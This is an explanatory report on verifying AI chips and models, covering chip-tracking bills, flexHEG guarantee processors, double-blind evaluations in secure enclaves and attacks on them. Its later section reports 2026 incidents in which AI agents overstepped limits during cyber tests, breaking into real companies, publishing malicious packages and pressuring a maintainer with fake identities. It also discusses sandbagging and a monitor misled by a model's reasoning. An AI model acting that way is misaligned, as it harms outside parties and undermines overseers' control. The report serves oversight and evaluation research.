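Press accounts disagree about what the Chip Security Act would require. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a congressional statement that the US Department of Commerce would have to require location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill would not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch. The text quoted by Avellar and Grunewald calls for location verification by whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate". Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*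 reports that by December 2026 the bill was set to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Companies might therefore be able to comply without changing the chips. The bill would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, so a foreign buyer cannot assume that the requirements will stay this modest.

Two related bills would restrict sales rather than monitor chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block exports to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act would push American allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included all three bills. Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to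 include them in the final version. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

### Nvidia's own location software

In December 2025 Nvidia revealed software that could track chips, now called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had earlier said that such tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in by measuring how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). Nvidia also said that its chips had no remote off-switch or built-in physical trackers.

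Customers could choose whether to install the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because smugglers could decline to install it. In November 2026, however, Nvidia began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

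Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, though that number doesn't show whether the software catches smugglers. The company also plans to visit customers to check that the chips are where they should be. It has not announced penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will check locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

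The host installs the program itself, can read the source code, and can confirm that the program only collects data and cannot switch off a chip. But the data go to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and they include each chip's location, how busy it is, and how much power it draws. Petrie and Aarne suggest that patterns in power use could reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. A neocloud that installs the software to prove where its chips are may therefore also be giving Nvidia, its supplier, information about its customers' work.

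### A sealed processor beside the chip

Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is used for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called *flexHEG* that could. The design is based on an idea by co-author David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the report.

In a flexHEG, the AI chip sits inside a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the *guarantee processor*. Ideally, everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can record and encrypt it, and can block work that breaks an agreed rule. If sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. The parties can also choose a version that destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

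Suppose a treaty limits the training of any one model to 20 units of computing, and a company trains a model on three chips that use 4, 5 and 3 units. Each chip's guarantee processor signs a receipt for that chip's share. The processors then combine the receipts and report only that the total was under 20, so the other country does not learn that it was 12.

The company may also have to prove that it did not secretly train a second model. If its data centre can supply 100 units of computing in a month, and the receipts show 70 units of permitted work and 30 of idle time, no capacity was left for a secret project. If the receipts account for only 90 units, the company has to explain the other 10.

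A guarantee processor can enforce rules based only on what it can detect in the computation. If a model searches a program for security flaws, the processor cannot detect whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also evade a size limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them later, although Petrie and colleagues expect the result to be less capable than one large model.

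### What exists and what the host must trust

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the rules they can support. In the companion report, Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale use by 2027, but their own estimates make this look optimistic for guarantee processors built into new AI chips. They estimated that such chips would replace older ones in the most advanced AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began. If a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, when the reports were written, the new chips would have done so no earlier than the end of 2028. Guarantee processors could be added to existing chips sooner, but attackers could bypass them more easily.

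Nobody had built a complete flexHEG when Petrie and Aarne wrote. They mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use from outside. Some other parts exist separately. Nvidia sells chips that can encrypt data and attest to the software they run, much like the secure enclaves in the next case. IBM and Private Machines sell four devices whose enclosures have the highest rating under an American security standard. But AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so their enclosures also have to let air or coolant through without letting an attacker in.

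Several parts would still require trust. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best enclosures available. The makers of those enclosures also publish little about how they work, which conflicts with a plan that relies on open designs. The AI chip itself would probably remain a trade secret, but this would matter less if a guarantee processor controlled all its connections. A dishonest processor could also hide information in the receipts, because they are digital signatures. Gustavus Simmons studied the same problem in treaty sensors.

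### Could the device spy on its host or shut it down?

A processor that can block forbidden training runs can also block permitted ones, and one with access to all the data entering and leaving a chip could copy that data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse".

One reply is to limit what the device can do. It could issue receipts without being able to block work, and the mechanism that destroys a chip could be kept separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a permanent list of permitted uses that no authority could take away. These limits are useful only if they survive software updates. Dalrymple originally proposed preventing any update from adding surveillance, but the report concludes that this is probably not feasible in early versions.

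Some of the proposed rules would deliberately give an outsider control. A chip might need a licence that expires unless an authority renews it, which the report describes as effectively a remote off-switch. It might also stop working unless it installed an update every three months. A host that rejected an update because it suspected spying would have at most three months before its machines stopped. Petrie and colleagues would require several states to approve each change, which protects a host only if one of those states is willing to object on its behalf.

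Publishing the design and source code would let the host's experts look for backdoors, but they would also have to check that the finished device matches what they had read. Huawei's evaluators struggled to do this for software alone. For the hardware, Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips or using FPGAs, which are chips that users can configure after manufacture. Their regular structure may make them easier to check. Random selection works less well here than it did for a single treaty sensor, because a spy may need to alter only a few chips in a large data centre. If 10 of 100,000 chips were rigged and the host destroyed 1,000 to examine them, it would have only about a 10% chance of picking any of the 10.

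Joint manufacture offers better protection against a single dishonest supplier. Three manufacturers could each provide a guarantee processor, and the device would act only when at least two processors agreed, so one rogue processor's vote could not shut down the chip. But all three would have access to the host's data, so the design would also have to prevent any of them from sending data out by itself. Petrie and Aarne add that more processors may give a saboteur more opportunities to interfere.

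If the United States and China relied on this arrangement, each would want at least one processor from a factory it trusted, and neither would want the other to control two of the three. They would also have to let each other's experts examine the factories. The Match Act would work against this arrangement by making it harder for China to obtain the equipment for such a factory.

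## Secret AI tests run in sealed hardware

Chip makers already sell *secure enclaves*, whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. These devices are simpler than the guarantee processors proposed for AI chips. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had used enclaves to test a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The aim was a *double-blind evaluation*, in which the evaluators never see the model's weights and the company never sees the evaluators' prompts.

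### What each side stands to lose

Evaluators usually test a private model through an interface that its developer runs. Their prompts arrive on the developer's servers as readable text and could end up in its training data, as in the earlier example of leaked prompts. Evaluators of open models avoid this by downloading the weights and running the test on their own machines. Developers of private models rarely agree to that, because the weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce. Trask and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret.

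Some evaluators have compromised by withholding only some of their tests from AI companies. The designers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set but did not send their fully private set through the company's interface.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that an evaluation needs to keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's test secret. While testing is voluntary, a developer worried about the security of its weights can refuse to take part without penalty. They found that most proposals for secure testing protected only the developer. One design, for example, required the model's owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code.

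They also considered a neutral intermediary that would see everything and tell each side only what it needed to know. This requires an organisation that both sides trust and a developer willing to give up some control. An enclave is meant to do the intermediary's job with hardware.

### How a secure enclave works

Enclaves were a response to the problem of renting a computer from someone dishonest. The owner could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. The enclave protects the customer in five steps:

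1. **A key built into the chip.** The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. **Encrypted memory.** When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops.
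3. **Measurement.** Before each layer of software starts, the layer below it computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes.
4. **Attestation.** In the computing sense used here, this is a signed statement by the chip of which software it is running. It contains the hashes and a random number that the customer has just supplied, so nobody can reuse an old statement. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which lets the customer open an encrypted connection to that enclave and no other.
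5. **Release of the data.** The customer compares the hashes with the expected values and sends the data only if they all match.

The measurements form a chain. In a typical design, if $L_i$ is the software in layer $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, each measurement includes the one before it:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1}, L_i)$$

If somebody alters the operating system, its measurement and every later one change, so the customer can detect the alteration from the last measurement alone.

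A matching hash proves only that the software is the expected version, so the customer still has to find out what that version does. *Reproducible builds* solve this problem because anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same hash. Not every customer has to compile the code, since one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. Huawei could not reliably produce reproducible builds for the equipment it sold to British networks.

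The lowest layers of software are closed-source, so customers have to trust Intel or AMD for them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which stops a cloud company from altering them to attack a single customer.

An AI model runs mostly on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection has to cover that chip too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the GPU starts in a protected mode and produces its own attestation. The system encrypts the link between the GPU and the main processor, and any links between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, models with these protections run at up to 98% of their normal speed.

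### How two parties can approve code they cannot read

These steps protect a customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other.

Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires can write a short program that compares two numbers, prints the name of the richer person and deletes the numbers. Both read the program, check the attestation to make sure the enclave is running it, and then send their balances.

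This works because both millionaires can read all the code. But in an AI test, the code that runs the model may contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal how the test works. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions on an agreed list.

Suppose a developer hides a section of code that makes 500 calls to functions from PyTorch, a public library for building AI models. These functions add, multiply and rearrange numbers, and none of them can open a network connection or write to a file outside the enclave, so the hidden section cannot send the prompts to the developer. A program in the enclave checks every hidden call against the list of allowed functions and reports to the evaluator whether they all passed. The evaluator learns that the section is harmless without learning the order of the calls,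 which is the trade secret. The evaluator can hide code in the same way, using a list that also excludes functions that would reveal the weights.

The results still have to leave the enclave, and either side could try to hide information in them, much as the signatures from Gustavus Simmons's treaty sensors could contain a hidden message. If the developer received the model's answers, code the developer had hidden could encode the test prompts in them. The parties can prevent this leak by sending the results only to the evaluator.

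The evaluator might try to smuggle out the weights instead. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes. A test that returns 1,000 answers of 2 kilobytes each releases 2 megabytes, which could hold at most one ten-thousandth of the weights. A single percentage score with one decimal place could carry only about ten bits. Giving the evaluator very little output protects the weights best, but it also prevents the evaluator from checking the test properly.

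PySyft, free software from the non-profit organisation OpenMined, manages the process. Each party can first upload a *mock*, a fake model or test with the same format as the real one, so that the other can write code for it. The parties then upload their real code and data, and the enclave runs only what both have approved. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, but has no other advantage.

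### The 2024 pilot

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an early trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

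The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, reviewing and approving the computation. Participants said they had seen too much technical detail and wanted something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure connection.

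The researchers could see the model's entire architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot fell short of the main goal because neither organisation was protecting a real secret.

### The Gemini trials

The 2026 trials involved real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model released in 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate safety test. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted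 the model's answers, and its own staff judged them.

Singapore's AI safety institute ran the other trial. It used its own private prompts to try to get the same model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues do not report the model's scores or the number of prompts. The trials therefore show that organisations with something to lose can complete the procedure, but not whether secrecy changed the result. MLCommons could check this by testing a model on both its published practice prompts and its reserve prompts. If the two sets were equally hard and the model did much better on the published one, leakage would be the likely reason.

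The paper is candid about where the trials fell short of the design:

- Google runs Gemini with some proprietary code, and replacing it with functions from public libraries would have taken too much engineering. AVERI could neither inspect all of this code nor confine it to the permitted list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.
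- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build needs a private signing key as an input. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the builds.
- Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, as in 2024.

### How much the evaluators still had to trust Google

Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google could "cryptographically verify" that both the model and the test data stayed private. Trask and colleagues are more careful. They say cheating is still possible with an enclave, but would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to collude.

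That argument is much weaker when the cloud company also owns the model. If Google had wanted to read AVERI's prompts, it might not have needed Intel's help. It could have put a leak in the proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect, or used its verification service to approve an altered operating system. In either case the encryption would still have worked, but Google would have controlled the software that handled the decrypted prompts.

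In these trials, the cryptography stopped people from reading the prompts in the server's memory or on the network, as long as the server was running the intended software and that software did not leak them. The evaluators had to trust Google that part of this condition was met, so "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong a description of the trials.

The trials still protected the prompts better than the usual arrangement, in which prompts arrive through an ordinary interface and may be logged. An engineer who collects training data a year later may then include them without knowing what they are. Somebody at Google would probably have had to deliberately write code that leaked the prompts, or falsify the attestation, to read them in the enclave. There is no evidence that anyone did, and a company has good reason not to risk its reputation for a few test questions.

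The 2024 pilot was better in one respect, because Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation and neither was the company under test. A future trial could use a cloud company with no stake in the model, and the evaluator could check the chip makers' signatures itself. The proprietary code would still be a problem, and Google might have to rewrite it or let a few of the evaluator's engineers read it under a confidentiality agreement.

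The evaluators also need to know that they tested the model the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit a more cautious version than the one it sells. The attestation in the Gemini trials identified the software, but Trask and colleagues do not describe a check that the weights matched those in Google's public service. The enclave could compute a hash of the weights it tested. The developer would then have to prove that the weights in its public service had the same hash, which would probably mean running that service in enclaves too.

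Some companies already sell AI services that run this way, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how to audit them. An auditor compares each attestation with the published hashes of public source code, and public logs let others check later what ran on a given day. Miller also reports that a security researcher recently planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' prompts to AI providers, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which offers only enclave-based services. This does not prove that anyone broke an enclave, since prompts can leak before they reach one.

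Evaluators could use the researcher's trick to detect leaks. For example, AVERI could invent a chemical compound and name it in only one reserve prompt. If a later Gemini model produced the name, the prompt must have leaked. Failure to produce it would be only weak evidence that the prompts had stayed secret.

### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that used physical access to a server to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. This contradicts Trask and colleagues, who write that a cloud company could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys included some that sign attestations, and an attacker could use these to defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs as well. The Gemini trials relied on Intel's and Nvidia's protection.

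Intel (2025) replied that its enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media. A manufacturer can reasonably exclude such attacks if the cloud company guards its buildings and has no interest in its customers' data. In the Gemini trials, however, the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company that had physical access to the hardware.

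Moving the machine to the evaluator's building would let the evaluator attack the enclave to get the weights instead. The safest place is probably a data centre that neither side controls, but both sides would then have to trust its owner, and the enclave was supposed to remove the need for a trusted intermediary.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation from the first AMD processors to have the company's current type of enclave. Customers normally avoid known flaws by refusing to send data to a chip with outdated software, but someone with the root secret could make an outdated chip appear up to date. This attack does not apply directly to the Gemini trials, which used an Intel processor.

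Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a standard from the security company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until a machine proves it meets the developer's conditions. According to the article, customers cannot detect a stolen key by checking signatures more carefully.

New attacks on enclaves appear regularly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, cites attacks presented at the same leading security conference in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Isaac and colleagues suggest double-blind testing for cybersecurity and for government bodies, but these are the tests that a hostile state would most want to steal. An enclave seems adequate for prompts whose leak would spoil a benchmark, but it is less suitable for prompts that contain classified information about weapons, at least if somebody else owns the machine.

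Purely mathematical methods would remove the need to trust a chip. A *zero-knowledge proof*, for example, can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges such proofs far too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters. Computing directly on encrypted data is also several orders of magnitude too slow.

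### Tests that need deeper access

Double-blind evaluation suits tests with a fixed list of prompts and a clear way to score the answers, but it is less suitable for several other kinds of test.

Some evaluators study a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes. Others need the exact probability the model gives to each possible next word. Trask and colleagues say evaluators often need direct access to the weights for this work. An enclave could run some of these tests, but detailed measurements of a model's internals may reveal the developer's trade secrets. The developer would probably insist on reviewing the test code closely and limiting the output.

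Exploratory research also takes many attempts. In the 2024 pilot, the participants spent almost 27 minutes agreeing on one very simple computation. If a researcher wanted to try 100 ideas and each needed the same discussion, the approvals would take about 45 hours. The parties could approve a general set of tools once, but then the developer would know less about what each experiment would do.

The method also has to work for larger models. The H100 used in the trials has 80 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 H100s. Nvidia's newer chips have more memory and can work in protected groups of up to eight, but Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of many machines. The organisers of the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster might reveal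 how a model is built.

Evaluators may also need to read the model's answers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises evaluators to review transcripts for signs that a model has cheated. AVERI could do this because it received the answers. But the general design sends the evaluator only overall scores, and Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a similar "clean room" that releases only the agreed results. If a software fault left a third of the model's answers blank and the scoring program counted blanks as safe, the evaluator might see only that 92% of the answers were safe and would not know about the fault.

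AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, are even harder to test in an enclave, because many need the internet and an enclave has to restrict outgoing messages. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make dangerous tests safer, because if a model altered its own weights or test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. But Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a later change would go unnoticed unless the enclave kept measuring itself.

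A developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks whenever it appeared to be under test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. Hiding the exact prompts helps a little, because the developer cannot train the model to recognise them. But the model might still recognise the general style of a safety test, and the enclave would pass on its misleading answers unchanged. To find out whether the developer had trained the model this way, an evaluator would probably need to examine the training data and records, which developers guard almost as closely as the weights.

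## AI tests run on the evaluator's own systems

An AI agent that has to break into a practice network needs more freedom than a secure enclave allows, so evaluators often run such tests on their own machines. The developer's servers still run the model. When the model writes a command, the evaluator's computers carry it out and send back the result. This may repeat hundreds of times. A developer that keeps these messages can read what the model tried to do but may not be able to inspect the network where the commands took effect.

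Developers usually protect their strongest public models with *classifiers*, filters that block requests such as those for malware. A test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers instead of the model, so developers let trusted evaluators work without them. The test environment is then the main barrier between a model instructed to attack computers and the computers outside the test.

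In 2026 this barrier proved inadequate at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and at Irregular, a private company that tests models for several developers.

### Zero data retention

Under *zero data retention*, the developer does not keep prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that its staff cannot review them. OpenAI has also offered the arrangement to outside evaluators "where needed", including for tests of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). If the developer keeps its promise, secret prompts can't end up in its training data. Irregular keeps its test designs private for a similar reason, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

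When something goes wrong, the developer can't search old tests for similar incidents or study why the model misbehaved unless the evaluator has kept records and hands them over. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers check each interaction separately. In August 2026 it previewed a system meant to detect such patterns and send OpenAI only a narrow warning. Anthropic instead requires 30 days' data retention from business customers who use its strongest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

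OpenAI's account of the summer incidents doesn't mention zero data retention, so the tests may or may not have run under it.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | Nobody |
| April | The earliest of three more Anthropic cases | Nobody |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its stored records and finds the three later cases | Anthropic |
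| 25 July | AISI starts a series of test runs, and agents begin acting outside them | Nobody |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the victims | Irregular and two of the three victims |
| 28 July | AISI detects unusual traffic and stops its tests | AISI |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a separate case | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three cases | The public |
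| 3 August | AISI tells OpenAI about its model's part in the July runs | OpenAI |
| 4 August | AISI and OpenAI publish their accounts | The public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January case, which it publishes on 9 September | Anthropic, then the public |

AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they contained the incident within about an hour.

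AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

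These figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The percentages are only a rough guide to how the models differ, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online.

Irregular's tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Irregular had also invented a target company whose name matched a real website's address. In a small share of runs, models from several developers attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model exploited a basic weakness in the site, then found and used login details for it.

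Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes more varied cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

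Meta's case also involved Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. A fault at one evaluator can therefore affect several competing developers at once.

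### How the developers found out

OpenAI learned of both its cases from the evaluators. Anthropic found its own in stored *transcripts*, records of what a model read, wrote and did during a test. It had the transcripts because it ran the tests itself, in environments that Irregular had built. It started searching them only after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face.

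Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the company's investigation then found several customers' models had attacked the same site. OpenAI therefore probably learned of its case because Anthropic, a competitor, had kept and searched its own transcripts. Meta may have learned of its case the same way.

Keeping transcripts did not help much until somebody read them. Anthropic's earliest case in the first search had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January case for about seven. A 30-day retention limit would have deleted both records before anyone looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and that outside evaluations were the main thing its security work had missed.

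The break-ins were so rare that random checks would probably have missed them, as with the improper selectors at Bad Aibling. Six of the 141,006 runs covered by the first search contained a break-in. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

Even the full search missed the January case, because the AI agent Anthropic used overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluation group that was to investigate the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported no further cases of similar or greater severity.

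The transcripts also helped Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning as well as the faulty set-up.

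A developer's transcripts are not a complete record, though. Anthropic tested a monitor that read the models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor too. AISI's alarm came from network traffic, which the evaluator was better placed to see. AISI could also compare agents from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token that another developer's agent had left online, and neither developer's transcripts alone would have shown both agents' actions.

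Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That complaint seems fair, given what prompted the search.

### Who answers for harm to outsiders

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 cover confidentiality and an evaluator's right to publish. They don't cover damage to other people's computers, although the full contracts may. A clause on such damage could settle whether the developer or the evaluator pays for it, but it could not by itself take away the rights of a website owner who never signed the contract.

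Irregular and Anthropic both contributed to the failures at Irregular. Irregular built the environment and chose the company name. Anthropic ran its models without their usual safeguards and gave them a prompt saying there was no internet access. In its July account, Anthropic blames a "misconfiguration" in one place and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in another. A misconfiguration would be mostly Irregular's mistake, while a misunderstanding would mean that neither company had checked what the other assumed. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a sensible way to improve its procedures but doesn't settle who is legally liable.

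The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. Since the developer and the evaluator could each have prevented the attack, it would probably be fairer to let the victim claim against either than to make the victim work out which company left the connection open. The two companies could then divide the cost.

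Existing law may give victims a claim. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* raises possible questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but reports that it was unclear whether any authority had opened an investigation. It also criticises Irregular for not giving the total number of incidents. Irregular had argued that the public disclosures all referred to one underlying issue, but Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared cause doesn't make several attacks a single incident.

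Victims may depend entirely on the developer or evaluator to warn them. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. AISI contacted affected parties and worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. Irregular says it made sure the affected parties were notified.

### Telling the developer

AISI took six days to tell OpenAI what it had found. During that time, OpenAI could not warn other evaluators who might be running the same model with similar settings.

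OpenAI's general security terms require suppliers to give written notice within 48 hours of learning of an incident. These terms may not apply to evaluators, let alone a government institute. The incidents they cover are also those that compromise the supplier's work or OpenAI's data, and an attack on a third party's website might not compromise either.

Confidentiality could make it harder to warn those affected. Under the published excerpts, the outputs of an unreleased OpenAI model are confidential, and the evaluator may not disclose them without permission unless an exception applies, such as a legal duty. If an evaluator discovers that such a model has stolen passwords from a small company, the evaluator may need to show the company part of the transcript to explain what happened. It may also need to warn another developer whose model ran in the same environment. A useful notice clause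 would give advance permission for both warnings and set a deadline for telling OpenAI. Irregular has called for the parties to agree, before an incident occurs, on rules for sharing transcripts.

### What the companies and AISI changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

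- The prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. It tells the model that it *should not* use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no connection.
- Tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its agreed scope.
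- The evaluator confirms that the task has a solution. It also has the model look for ways out of the test environment under close human supervision.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs. If the model breaks the agreed scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These measures address several causes of the incidents. In some AISI runs, for example, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. But the published practices set no deadline for telling Anthropic about an incident.

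AISI announced similar changes and now requires staff to justify internet access. OpenAI promised on 4 August to review how it agrees scope with evaluators, approves internet access and the use of lowered safeguards, and sets rules for monitoring, stopping tests and reporting incidents. A promise to review is weaker evidence of change than Anthropic's list. According to Semafor, Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, though it argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it. A model that does poorly without online tools might be much more dangerous with them.

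Monitoring is also hard because a model that is supposed to attack a practice network looks suspicious all the time. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If a monitor caught the one real incident in 10,000 runs but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, staff would have about 100 false alarms to check. Automatically stopping every flagged run would also spoil the test.

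### Could developers supervise without seeing the test?

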